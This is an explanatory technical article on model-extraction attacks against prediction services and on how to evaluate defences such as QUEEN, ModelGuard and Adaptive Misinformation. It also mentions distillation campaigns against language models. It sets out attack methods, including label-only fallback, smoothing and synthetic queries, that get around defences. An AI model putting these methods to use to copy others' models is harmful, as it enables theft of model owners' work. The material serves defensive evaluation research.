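# Why defences against model extraction stop some attacks and not others, and how to test them

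## What model extraction is and what defences change

In model extraction, an attacker who can only send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its answers uses those answers to train a new model that behaves much like the original. Many defences alter the answers, and how well that works depends heavily on which part of the answer the attacker uses. In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested a defence of the same name, which replaces some of the returned probabilities with ones computed to push a copy's training in the wrong direction. The model under attack sorted images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. QUEEN cut the accuracy of a copy trained on the probabilities from 87.42% to 10.00%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. It cut the accuracy of a copy trained only on the name of the most probable class from 83.78% to 81.17%, presumably because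 it left most of those names unchanged. An attacker facing QUEEN could therefore ignore the probabilities, train on the class names, and get a copy 6.25 points less accurate than one trained on the undefended model's probabilities.

### The service and its answers

In a prediction service, a company trains a model, keeps it on its own servers and lets customers use it through a programming interface, often for a fee per use. Each input a customer sends is a query. The customer sees inputs and outputs but nothing of the model's architecture or parameters (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). The model behind the interface is the victim model, and the attacker's copy is the clone. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists other common names, including "oracle", "secret model" and "mentor model" for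 the victim model, and "knockoff", "surrogate" and "copycat" for the clone.

A classifier computes one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. For class i with score z_i, the probability is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j, so every value is positive and they add up to 1. If a classifier with the classes cat, dog, fox and rabbit gives a photo the scores 0.44, 1.63, 1.24 and 0, the softmax output is (0.14, 0.46, 0.31, 0.09). This list is the soft label, and the hard label is just "dog", the class with the largest probability. Training code usually represents the hard label as a list too, with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 everywhere else, which here gives (0, 1, 0, 0).

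To train a clone, the attacker needs inputs but not their correct answers, because the victim supplies the answers. Chen and colleagues gave their main attacker 50,000 queries. For the CIFAR-10 victim, the images came from TinyImageNet, a different and more general collection. The attacker sends each image, stores the victim's answer y, and then trains the clone, treating y as the correct answer. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy, −Σ y_k log q_k, where q_k is the probability the clone gives to class k. Training adjusts the clone's parameters to lower the average cross-entropy over all the queries.

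In a direct-query attack, y is the soft label exactly as the service returns it. In a label-only attack, y is the hard label, even if the service offered more. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) calls these the "Naive Attack" and the "Top-1 Attack". Engineers routinely train on another model's probabilities to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. They call this distillation, and it is not in itself an attack.

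### How the problem arose, and why owners mind

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that commercial services were open to model extraction. They copied a digit classifier on Amazon's platform with 650 queries and a decision tree on BigML's, a smaller provider, with 1,150. Each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. The originals were models they had trained in their own accounts. They also tested an obvious defence, returning labels without probabilities. Extraction still worked, but it took up to 100 times more queries for some kinds of model. By 2023, Oliynyk and colleagues could draw on more than 100 papers about attacks and defences.

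The most obvious reason for owners to care about extraction is money. Tramèr and colleagues report that Google's minimum price in 2016 was $0.50 per 1,000 queries for models whose owners charged other users. At that rate, an attack with 50,000 queries would have cost $25. Training a model can cost far more. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites $61,000 for one training run of a language model that was large at the time, and adds that the search for a good design often costs more than the final run. An attacker who clones the model avoids most of these costs and all later query fees.

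Other attackers want a private copy of the model to practise on, rather than the service itself. With the copy's parameters, a spammer can look for messages that get past the filter, and someone curious about the training data can test whether it included a particular record. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive reconnaissance and distinguish it from theft.

Both concerns have recently extended to language models, which return text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named the same three laboratories and three others in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*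 (2026). The agencies advise American developers to detect suspicious use, share what they learn, and subtly alter the responses that suspected copiers receive. The last measure applies the idea behind QUEEN to text.

### Two ways to score a clone

Clone accuracy is the share of the victim's test set that the clone classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the clone predicts the same class as the victim, right or wrong. A thief who plans to resell the service wants accuracy, while an attacker who plans to use the clone to develop attacks on the victim wants fidelity, because attacks that work on a faithful copy are more likely to work on the original.

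A clone cannot have both perfect accuracy and perfect fidelity if the victim makes mistakes, as Jagielski and colleagues point out. The CIFAR-10 victim in the QUEEN tests classified 92.74% of test images correctly. A clone with perfect fidelity would repeat the victim's errors and so have the same accuracy, while a clone that made no errors would agree with the victim on only 92.74% of the images.

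Real clones do repeat their victims' errors. On a dataset of bird photographs, with no defence in place, Tang and colleagues report a highest clone accuracy of 71.28% and a highest fidelity (agreement with the victim) of 79.67%. A clone and its victim can both be right on at most 71.28% of the test images, so the clone with the highest fidelity must give the victim's own wrong answer on at least another 8.39%. An evaluation that reports only accuracy does not measure these copied errors.

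Papers name these metrics inconsistently, which can mislead anyone comparing published tables. Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" for agreement with the victim, which is fidelity. Tang and colleagues use the same term for correctness on the test set, which is clone accuracy. Chen and colleagues use "attack accuracy" and "attack agreement".

Most image experiments relevant to extraction defences use four datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, small pictures in 10 and 100 classes; Caltech256, photographs of objects in 256 classes; and CUB200, photographs of 200 bird species. Random guessing gives accuracies of 10%, 1%, 0.39% and 0.5% respectively, so a clone with 10% accuracy is a total failure on CIFAR-10 but a partial copy on the other three.

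### Where a defence can act

A service can alter the probabilities without changing the top class. Rounding is a mild way to do this. For example, rounding (0.14, 0.46, 0.31, 0.09) to one decimal place gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1), and the top class is still dog. A defence that never changes the top class is called label-preserving. It doesn't affect customers who read only the top class, but it can affect those who use the full list of probabilities, for instance to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data.

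Tang and colleagues measure the harm to those customers by adding up the absolute changes in probability across all classes, a sum that runs from 0 to 2. In the four-class example, the sum is 0.10 for rounding and 1.08 for returning only the hard label, (0, 1, 0, 0). In their main comparison, they limit the defences they can adjust this way to about 1.0, which is generous because it lets a defence shift half of the total probability from some classes to others.

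Changing the top label affects attackers who use only that label, but it also gives some honest users wrong answers. QUEEN changes some top labels, and it lowered the victim's own accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.74% to 90.01%, a loss of 2.73 points. Adaptive Misinformation, an older defence, tries to spare honest users by falsifying only the answers to inputs that look unlike the training data. In the same test, it lowered the victim's accuracy to 90.15%, a loss of 2.59 points. The label-only clone lost 2.61 points under QUEEN and 1.67 under Adaptive Misinformation, so honest users lost more accuracy than that attacker under both defences. Defences can reduce utility in two ways, by lowering the victim's accuracy and by distorting its probabilities, and a test that reports only one can understate the loss.

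The owner can also limit or screen queries instead of changing the answers. A limit may be a simple cap, or it may slow each further query. Chen and colleagues describe a scheme that makes the user's computer solve puzzles, with waiting times that grow as the user sends more queries. Screening means looking for patterns that honest customers would not produce. One method in Chen and colleagues' overview checks whether a user's queries follow the distribution expected of normal traffic.

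Tang and colleagues are sceptical of relying on this alone. Detection works only if the attacker's queries differ from everyone else's, which they consider a strong assumption, and a limit on what any one user may learn fails once attackers split the work among several accounts. Anthropic's complaint describes sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts. That is roughly 670 per account, so a cap of a thousand exchanges per account would not have stopped the average one.

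Oliynyk and colleagues note that detection by itself does not protect a model; the owner must then block the account or send it false answers. In practice, owners combine measures. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a mix of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

The last kind of defence makes a clone traceable, so the owner can prove the copying afterwards but not prevent it. To plant a watermark, the owner trains the victim to give preset, odd answers to a few secret inputs. A clone trained on the victim's answers may learn to give the same odd ones, so the owner can test a suspect model with the secret inputs. In fingerprinting, the owner trains the victim as usual, then searches for unusual inputs on which the victim and its copies answer alike. A recent method, *CREDIT* (2026), measures how much information the two models'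 internal representations share and counts the suspect as a copy if the amount is above a set threshold, with mathematical proofs to support the decision.

Any of these may help an owner in a dispute, but the owner has to find the suspect model first. Tang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both note that the owner may never find it if the attacker keeps the clone for private use or only needs it to prepare another attack.

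## Working out what each attacker learns from an answer

A tester can predict much of what a defence will do before training any clones. Each answer changes the clone by an amount that depends on the difference between that answer and the clone's prediction for the same input. A defence that alters answers can affect an attacker only through this difference, so the tester needs to check whether it changes the part of the answer that the attacker uses.

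### The training signal

Call the clone's raw scores, or logits, z and its probabilities q. For one query with returned answer y, the cross-entropy is C = −Σ y_k log q_k. The logarithm of the softmax formula is log q_k = z_k − log Σ exp(z_j). If z_i rises slightly, log q_i therefore rises at the rate 1 − q_i, and the log-probability of every other class falls at the rate q_i. Weighting these rates by y and adding them up gives

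∂C/∂z_i = q_i Σ y_k − y_i = q_i − y_i,

where the last step holds because the entries of y add up to 1. Training moves the logits downhill, against this slope, so the training signal on logit i is **y_i − q_i**, the returned probability minus the clone's current one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the same formula for ordinary distillation. Some attackers minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the cross-entropy. They get the same signal, since the two measures differ only by a quantity that the clone can't change.

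Some services return only the few most probable classes, so the returned probabilities no longer add up to 1. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) reported that OpenAI's interface cut its answers to 2% of the available values and AI21 Studio's to 0.03%. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) derives the signal for this case as y_i − S·q_i, where S is the sum of the returned probabilities. If a service returns only "class 1, 0.60", the signal is 0.60 times the hard-label signal. Its direction is the same, so the attacker learns about as much as from the label alone.

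Training adjusts the clone's parameters rather than its logits. Mazeika and colleagues write the parameter step as yᵀG, where row k of the matrix G is the direction that most raises the log-probability of class k. The returned probabilities, y, weight these directions and are all that the defender controls. G depends on the clone, which the defender can't see, so many defences train stand-in clones to estimate G. Because the step also depends on G, the angle between two signals on the logits is only a rough guide to the angle between the resulting parameter steps.

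### One altered answer

Suppose the true answer is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the defence returns (0.46, 0.09, 0.45), and the untrained clone gives each class 1/3. Subtracting 1/3 from each entry gives the signals below.

| Returned answer | What the attacker trains on | Signal on the three logits | Angle from the honest soft-label signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | Probabilities | (0.27, −0.03, −0.23) | 0° |
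| (0.46, 0.09, 0.45) | Probabilities | (0.13, −0.24, 0.12) | 82° |
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | Top label | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | 23° |
| (0.46, 0.09, 0.45) | Top label | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | 23° |

The cosine of the angle is the dot product of the two signals divided by the product of their lengths, here 0.0147 / (0.356 × 0.298) = 0.138, which gives an angle of 82 degrees. With this defence in place, a direct-query attacker gets a signal almost at right angles to the honest one. A label-only attacker gets a cruder signal than the honest probabilities would give, but it points in roughly the right direction and the defence does not change it.

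The absolute changes in the altered answer add up to 0.70. The answer is realistic because ModelGuard-W, one of the two defences that Tang and colleagues propose, would return almost exactly these numbers at that distortion limit. It solves a small optimisation problem to move probability towards the classes to which the victim gives the lowest probability, while staying within the limit and keeping the top class on top. In this example, no answer that keeps class 1 on top could turn the untrained clone's signal by more than about 83 degrees.

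The turn can become larger as the clone learns. If the clone has reached (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the honest signal is (0.10, 0, −0.10) and the altered one is (−0.04, −0.21, 0.25), about 129 degrees away, so the altered answer pushes the clone away from the truth. The altered signal vanishes only when the clone reproduces the altered answer, which still puts class 1 on top, by 0.46 to 0.45. A clone that fitted every altered answer perfectly would therefore name the right class for every query. Real clones fit imperfectly and have to generalise to new images, and a lead of 0.01 leaves them almost no room for error, compared with 0.30 in the honest answer.

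To reverse the signal completely, a defence usually has to change which class gets the highest probability. QUEEN's formula comes from working the same derivation backwards. To produce a signal of −(y − q), the service must return 2q − y, and Chen and colleagues estimate q by averaging the predictions of several stand-in clones. For the untrained clone in the example, this gives (0.07, 0.37, 0.57), which ranks the least likely class first. When the formula produces negative entries, QUEEN returns the valid list of probabilities closest in direction to the formula's result.

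### When the top class stays the same

A label-only attacker uses only the largest entry of each answer, so if a defence never changes the top class, the attacker gets the same labels for the same images with or without it. If the clone also starts from the same parameters and trains in the same order, it comes out the same. This holds even for attackers who use the half-trained clone to choose their next queries, because at every stage the clone is the same as it would be without the defence.

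In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built their defence around this limit. They accepted that the attacker could always fall back on the labels, and aimed to make every use of the probabilities less effective than using the labels alone. The accuracy a label-only attack reaches is called the label-only floor. A label-preserving defence can't push the best available attack below this floor, but it can push a direct-query attack below it. In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) adapted a label-preserving defence from one for language models. On CIFAR-10, ADS-C left the direct-query clone 29.7 points below the floor.

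Testers can use this argument as a simple check. If a defence preserves labels, a label-only attack should get the same result with and without it, apart from the randomness of training. A larger difference suggests that the defence changed labels or that the experiment was inconsistent. Comparing the labels directly takes even less work because it doesn't require training a clone. Ullah and Khojasteh compared them for 50,000 queries on each of two datasets and found no changes.

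Two conditions apply. The service must answer every query, because a limit or a block changes the training data even if the labels stay the same. There must also be a single top class, because otherwise the label depends on how the attacker's software breaks ties. In Tang and colleagues' example of rounding, (0.12, 0.31, 0.26, 0.31) becomes (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), so the class with 0.26 now ties for first place.

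### When the top class changes

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) separates defences that preserve accuracy from "accuracy-constrained" ones, which may change top labels as long as the victim's accuracy on ordinary inputs stays above a set level. Its example of the second kind is the defence in *Prediction Poisoning* (Schiele, Fritz and Orekondy), which returns a weighted average, (1 − α)y + αη, of the true answer y and a poisoned answer η. The defence chooses η to change the direction of the clone's training step as much as possible.

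The α at which the label flips depends on the victim's confidence. If η puts all its probability on class 3, the answer (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) reaches a tie at α = 1/3, where the service returns (0.40, 0.20, 0.40). If the victim had given class 1 a probability of 0.994, a tie would require an α of about one half. As the defence gets stronger, the victim's least confident answers tend to flip first.

A flipped label gives a label-only attacker a bad signal, (−0.33, −0.33, 0.67) in the example. The effect on the finished clone depends on how the flips are spread. Suppose the service labels a share f of very similar images as class 3 and the rest as class 1, the correct class. The signals average to zero when the clone gives class 1 a probability of 1 − f, so class 1 remains the clone's top prediction as long as f is below one half. Scattered flips should therefore do limited damage. But if the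 service flips a whole group of similar images to the same wrong class, the clone learns the error because the attacker has no majority of correct labels in that group.

Adaptive Misinformation relies on the attacker's inputs looking unfamiliar, so it should work less well when they resemble the training data, as Mazeika and colleagues point out. A useful test compares the share of labels the defence changes on the attacker's queries with the share it changes on ordinary ones.

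### What the probabilities add

An attacker can't recover everything about the victim from top labels, however many they collect. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) notes that multiplying all of the victim's logits by the same positive number changes no label. Doubling them in the example turns (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) into about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02), a much more confident answer with the same top label. The attacker can use labels to find where the victim switches from one class to another, but needs the probabilities to learn how confident its answers are on either side.

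The probabilities also show relations between classes. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture with the answer 0.72 cat, 0.20 fox, 0.06 dog and 0.02 rabbit. From this answer, the clone learns that the picture shows a cat and that it looks more like a fox than a rabbit. Much of the value may lie in such details about individual images. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) tested giving all images in a class the same average soft label, and this did no better than hard labels.

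Fang and colleagues also review the statistical argument that soft labels have lower variance. If 60% of pictures of a certain kind are class 1, each real-world label is a random draw, and a learner needs many draws to estimate the 60%. A good soft label supplies the estimate at once. This argument applies only partly to extraction, because the victim gives the same picture the same hard label every time. A label-only attacker sees (1, 0, 0) instead of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), and repeating the query won't remove this rounding error. The attacker needs more images near the boundary instead. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues' clone agreed with the victim on 97% of test images after training on the probabilities for 300 images. With labels only, it reached 96% after training on 19,200 images.

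All of this assumes that the victim spreads its probability over several classes, and well-trained classifiers often don't. Ullah and Khojasteh measured the total probability outside the top class for three victims. The median was about 8 in 10 million on CIFAR-10 and 6 in 1,000 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet it was 4 in 10,000, although that dataset has 200 classes, so the number of classes is a poor guide. For the median CIFAR-10 answer, the soft-label and hard-label signals differ by less than one part in a million on every logit. The undefended clones came out accordingly:

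| Victim | Clone trained on probabilities | Clone trained on top labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.44% | 81.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.34% | 47.01% |

Both gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. But the medians don't reflect a minority of less certain predictions. For 13.4% of CIFAR-100 inputs, the top class was less than about 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up.

Tang and colleagues got a very different result on CIFAR-100. Their clone of an undefended model reached 65.96% with probabilities and 55.54% with labels, a gap of more than ten points. The choice of queries probably explains much of the difference. Ullah and Khojasteh's attacker sent the victim's own training images, on which a model tends to be most confident, while Tang and colleagues' attacker sent images from another collection. Tang and colleagues had also trained their victims with extra outlier images,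 which teaches a model to be less certain about unfamiliar inputs. The two studies differ in other ways too, including the networks used, so comparing them can't show how much each factor matters. A tester should measure the probability outside the top class on the queries the attacker will send.

Probabilities may still help an attacker even if direct-query and label-only attacks nearly tie without a defence. Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, so small ones count for more in training. At T = 4, an answer of (0.994, 0.004, 0.002) becomes about (0.683, 0.172, 0.145). When Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-100 victim returned answers softened in this way, clone accuracy rose by 4.7 points. On CIFAR-10 it fell by 1.0 point, presumably because the tiny probabilities there held little useful structure. An attacker who receives unrounded probabilities can soften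 them without the victim's help, by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This is worth trying before concluding from a near tie that the probabilities are safe to publish.

### What the attacker already has

A clone has to learn features, such as the shape of a beak or the texture of fur, and which features go with which class. Only the victim's answers reveal which class it assigns to an image, but the clone can learn features from other sources. An attacker can start from a network pretrained on a public dataset. In a semi-supervised attack, the clone also learns from images the victim never labelled, for instance by predicting how far an image has been rotated.

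Either way, the attacker should need fewer answers. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports an attack that uses a pretrained image generator. The victim was trained on ImageNette, a small set of everyday images, and had an accuracy of 92.2%. With 1,000 queries, the attack produced a clone with an accuracy of 83.9%, while five earlier attacks with the same number of queries reached between 10.3% and 11.8%.

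A semi-supervised attacker who trains on altered probabilities still learns from the alterations, even with good features, because the signal from each answer is still y − q. In Tang and colleagues' tests, such an attack lost accuracy along with the direct-query attack. If the attacker combines good features with hard labels instead, a label-preserving defence leaves the training data unchanged. Pretraining should then raise the accuracy the attacker can reach from labels alone, so the defence protects less than a test with a clone trained from scratch would suggest.

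### Predictions for each defence and attacker

A recovery attack estimates the true answer from the altered one and trains on the estimate, so its signal is the estimate minus q. It works well if the altered answer still identifies the true one. If many true answers lead to the same altered answer, the attacker can do little better than use their average.

The grid shows the predicted change in clone accuracy compared with the same attack on an undefended victim. It assumes that the victim's probabilities for the attacker's queries contain useful detail. The grid omits watermarks and fingerprints because they leave nearly all ordinary answers unchanged, so they should barely affect any of these attacks.

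| Defence | Direct-query | Label-only | Semi-supervised or pretrained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser probabilities (rounding, top few classes) | Small loss: the signal keeps most of its direction | None, apart from ties: the largest entry survives | Small loss or none: features come from other data | Small loss: the missing digits are gone, but they mattered little |
| Hard label only | Falls to the label-only floor: no probabilities are left | None: the labels are the same | Moderate loss if it used probabilities, none if it used labels | Falls to about the floor: many true answers share one label |
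| Altered probabilities, same top class (ModelGuard-W, ADS-C) | Large loss, possibly to below the floor: the signal turns | None: the training data are identical | Large loss if it trains on the probabilities, none if it trains on labels | Anywhere from no loss to the floor: depends on how well the altered answer identifies the true one |
| Altered probabilities, some top classes changed (QUEEN, Adaptive Misinformation) | Large loss: the signal can reverse | Loss grows with the share of labels changed, most of all if similar images get the same wrong label | Smaller loss from scattered wrong labels, which similar images can correct; little help against consistent ones | Varies: the estimate must restore the top class as well as the probabilities |
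| Query limits or blocking | Loss depends on how many answers get through | Larger loss: each label holds less information | Smallest loss: a few answers go a long way | At least the direct-query loss: repeated queries to improve the estimate use up the allowance |

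## Choosing the attackers and measuring them without a defence

To check the grid's predictions, a tester attacks the same victim several times, with and without the defence, and compares the clones. The results are easy to misread if the attackers also differ in their images, networks or training time. The tester should settle those choices and measure every attacker against the undefended victim before trying any defence.

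### Describing the attacker

Few published attacks are directly comparable. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. They sorted the attacks by the kind of images the attacker has, what the service returns, and whether the clone has the victim's architecture, which gives 24 combinations. No combination contained more than 11 papers, and a quarter contained none. In their view, two attacks can be meaningfully compared only within the same combination, because extra knowledge makes an attack easier.

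They recommend stating all of this in every test, along with the query budget and any pretraining. Authors often leave out the pretraining, and 29 of the 47 papers did not specify which weights the clone started from. The tester should also check whether the attacker's images overlap with the victim's training or test data. If the attacker has the victim label a validation set, those queries should ideally count towards the budget.

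The query budget is an upper limit on how many queries an attack can make. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish it from the number the attack needs, which may be much smaller. If a clone stops improving after 20,000 queries, a table that lists only a budget of 50,000 overstates how many the attack needs.

Some researchers consider attackers with a lot of knowledge more useful for testing defences, because these attackers give a better estimate of the worst case. Tang and colleagues used an attacker that knows the victim's architecture, uses it for the clone, and starts from the same pretrained weights. The evidence on architecture is mixed. Schiele and colleagues found that the choice of architecture made no difference to their attacks, but in *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) found that clones simpler than the victim agreed with it significantly less often. Using the victim's own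 architecture is therefore the cautious option.

### Getting the queries

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) split an attack into two steps: collecting the victim's answers to a set of images, and training a clone on them. A tester can combine any way of choosing images with any way of training, but a tester who changes both at once can't tell which one made the difference.

Their method, usually called KnockoffNet, sends the victim model natural images, meaning real photographs from a collection the attacker already has. The photographs don't have to resemble the victim's training data. In the simplest form of the method, which Tang and colleagues use, the attacker picks the photographs at random.

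An attacker with few real images can make synthetic ones. JBDA-TR, a method from Juuti and colleagues, starts from a small set of real images, called seeds, and works in rounds:

1. The attacker queries the victim with the current images and trains a clone on the answers.
2. For each image, the attacker picks a class at random and works out which small change to every pixel would make the clone favour that class.
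3. The attacker adds the changed images to the set and starts the next round, until the set reaches the planned size.

An older method pushed each image towards whichever other class was easiest to reach. The new images tended to cluster in the same places and revealed little more about the victim model, so Juuti and colleagues chose the classes at random.

The source of an attack's query images can affect clone accuracy more than the defence does. Schiele and colleagues ran four attacks on undefended victims, giving each attack 50,000 queries and training the clones on the victims' output probabilities. Against the CIFAR-10 victim, clone accuracy ranged from 20.7% for one of the synthetic methods to 78.7% for KnockoffNet. On CUB200, the bird photographs, it ranged from 3.9% to 65.1%. If a defence's published test used only a weak synthetic attack, low clone accuracy is little evidence that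 the defence works.

Natural images are better for isolating the effect of the answers, because the tester can send exactly the same queries in every run. Tang and colleagues did this by fixing the random seed that selects the images. With synthetic images, the tester can fix only the seed images and the procedure, because later queries depend on the half-trained clone. A defence that misleads the clone also changes which images the attacker sends next, so any loss of accuracy reflects both worse answers and different queries.

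*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark for language models published in 2026, follows the same rule. For each pairing of an attack with a defence that alters responses, it trains new clones on the original and altered responses to the same queries, using the same settings. Any difference in the clones' performance must then come from the altered responses, apart from chance variation in training.

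### Keeping the training the same

Training settings can change a clone's quality as much as the choice of attack. Juuti and colleagues trained clones of a digit classifier on 100 real images, ten per class. With an older attack's fixed settings, including only ten passes through the data, agreement with the victim was 40.0%. Searching for a better learning rate and number of passes raised it to 82.9%. A tester who tuned the direct-query attack this carefully but ran the label-only attack with default settings would greatly overstate how much the probabilities help an attacker.

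Tang and colleagues trained every clone for 30 passes and used the same learning rate for all attackers against a given victim. Identical settings may still favour one attacker, since a clone trained on hard labels might learn best at a different learning rate. A tester who tunes the settings should give each attacker the same number of trials.

The tester should also use the same rule to choose every clone's final score. Tang and colleagues report the best test accuracy a clone reached at any point in training. A real attacker doesn't have the victim's test set and might stop at a worse point, so these scores slightly favour the attacker. That is reasonable for a worst-case test, provided the tester scores every clone this way. Repeating runs makes it easier to judge whether a difference of a point or two is meaningful. Juuti and colleagues averaged many of their results over ten different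 sets of seed images.

### A model design

The ModelGuard study by Tang and colleagues is a good example to follow because it tests many attackers against many defences in one setting. Its four victim models were trained on Caltech256, CUB200, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. The KnockoffNet attacker sends 50,000 images from ImageNet or TinyImageNet, depending on the victim. The JBDA-TR attacker starts from 1,000 seed images and, according to the labels on the study's runs, has the same budget of 50,000.

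The study has seven training strategies. Besides the direct-query and label-only attacks, it includes a semi-supervised attack, a "smoothing" attack that averages the answers to several versions of each image, and three recovery attacks. It runs them under eight conditions:

- no defence;
- hard labels only;
- rounding to one decimal place;
- Reverse Sigmoid, the defence by Lee and colleagues;
- MAD, the defence by Schiele and colleagues;
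- Adaptive Misinformation;
- the study's own two defences, ModelGuard-W and ModelGuard-S.

The semi-supervised and smoothing attacks use only natural images, which leaves 96 combinations of attack and condition for each victim.

According to Tang and colleagues, the full set takes about 800 hours of computing, even though they skipped runs whose results they could work out. For example, a label-only attack on an undefended victim trains on the same data as a direct-query attack on a service that returns only hard labels, so one run covers both. They also assumed that a recovery attacker who knows there is no defence leaves the answers unchanged, which makes it a direct-query attacker.

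A smaller test, with two attacks on natural images under three conditions, is much faster and takes less than 20 hours per victim. The example given for such a test pairs the direct-query attack with a recovery attack, so a tester should add a label-only run.

The design is still in use. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses it to compare defences on CIFAR-10 and adds QUEEN to the list.

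### What the attackers achieve without a defence

The table shows clone accuracy for the two basic attacks in the ModelGuard study with no defence. The last column shows the difference in percentage points.

| Victim and its accuracy | Query images | Direct-query | Label-only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256, 85.67% | Natural | 83.00% | 72.47% | 10.53 |
| CUB200, 82.19% | Natural | 71.28% | 49.10% | 22.18 |
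| CIFAR-100, 75.11% | Natural | 65.96% | 55.54% | 10.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.70% | Natural | 87.32% | 83.51% | 3.81 |
| Caltech256, 85.67% | Synthetic | 63.16% | 29.86% | 33.30 |
| CUB200, 82.19% | Synthetic | 28.48% | 11.48% | 17.00 |
| CIFAR-100, 75.11% | Synthetic | 40.52% | 22.57% | 17.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 93.70% | Synthetic | 75.50% | 62.55% | 12.95 |

The label-only column gives the label-only floor for each setting, below which no label-preserving defence can push the best attack, by the argument from Lee and colleagues. On Caltech256 with natural images, the floor is 72.47% and the undefended direct-query attack reaches 83.00%, so such a defence can lower the result by at most 10.53 points for an attacker who can ignore the probabilities. If a published test reported that a defence cut the direct-query clone by 25 points on this victim, the attacker could recover more than 14 of them by switching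 to labels.

On CIFAR-10, the corresponding maximum is only 3.81 points, and Tang and colleagues conclude that no label-preserving defence can be effective there. Yet 38 of the 47 papers reviewed by Oliynyk and colleagues used CIFAR-10, and only eight used CIFAR-100. Testing on CIFAR-10 alone reveals little about how useful a label-preserving defence would be for a victim with a wider gap.

The gaps don't carry over from one study to another either. Schiele and colleagues found a drop of 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and 23.4% on CUB200 when the service returned hard labels instead of probabilities. A tester therefore has to measure both attacks on the specific victim.

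Synthetic queries produce a wider gap on three of the four victims. A slightly altered image usually keeps its old label, so the label adds little information, while the probabilities shift with each alteration. A worse clone also produces worse images for the next round. These wider gaps matter only if the attacker has no natural images, because in all four cases the label-only attack with natural images beats the direct-query attack with synthetic ones, with 72.47% against 63.16% on Caltech256.

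The plain label-only attack may also understate the floor. When the service returned only hard labels, the smoothing attack reached 75.81% on Caltech256, against 72.47% for the plain attack. It queries three randomly cropped and flipped versions of each image and averages the answers. If two come back as "dog" and one as "fox", the clone trains on two-thirds dog and one-third fox, a rough soft label made from hard ones. This takes 150,000 queries instead of 50,000, so some of the gain may come from the extra answers. If the attacker can make that many queries, the most that a label-preserving defence can achieve on this victim falls from 10.53 to 7.19 points. The tester should subtract the best label-only result from the best undefended result, with the same query budget for both.

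The gap can also be measured in queries. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues needed 4,800 queries with probabilities to reach about 78% agreement with the victim, and 19,200 with labels alone. They cite prices of $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, so a defence that only forces this attacker to use labels would add between $14 and $144 to the cost of the queries.

Accuracy and agreement may understate how much probabilities help an attacker who wants the clone for developing further attacks. On traffic signs, Juuti and colleagues found that training the clone on probabilities instead of labels improved its agreement with the victim by at most three points. They then used the clones to design images intended to make the victim give a chosen wrong answer. With 50 real images per class, 25% of the designed images worked when the clone had learned from labels, and 35% when it had learned from probabilities.

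Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting the clone's fidelity as well as its accuracy, and always including the victim's accuracy. They warn against comparing success rates for adversarial images across papers, because the amount of change allowed to the images varies widely.

### Setting limits on the defence

A tester can make most defences stronger by accepting more harm to honest users. If the tester chooses the strength after seeing the clones, almost any defence can look good. The tester should decide beforehand how much harm is acceptable, then adjust every defence to stay within that limit.

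In their main comparison, Tang and colleagues require the top class to stay the same, in addition to the distortion limit of 1.0. They measure distortion by the ℓ1 distance, Σ |ŷ_k − y_k|, where y is the true answer and ŷ the returned one. Probability moved from one class to another therefore counts twice, once for each class. The limit applies to each answer, not to the average, so a defence can't exceed it on a few answers and compensate by leaving the rest unchanged.

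Returning only the hard label breaks this limit of 1.0 whenever the victim's top class has a probability below one half. If that probability is p, the top class gains 1 − p and the other classes together lose the same amount, for a distance of 2(1 − p). On Caltech256, the largest distance was 1.99, so at least one query had a top probability of about 0.005, only slightly above an even split among 256 classes.

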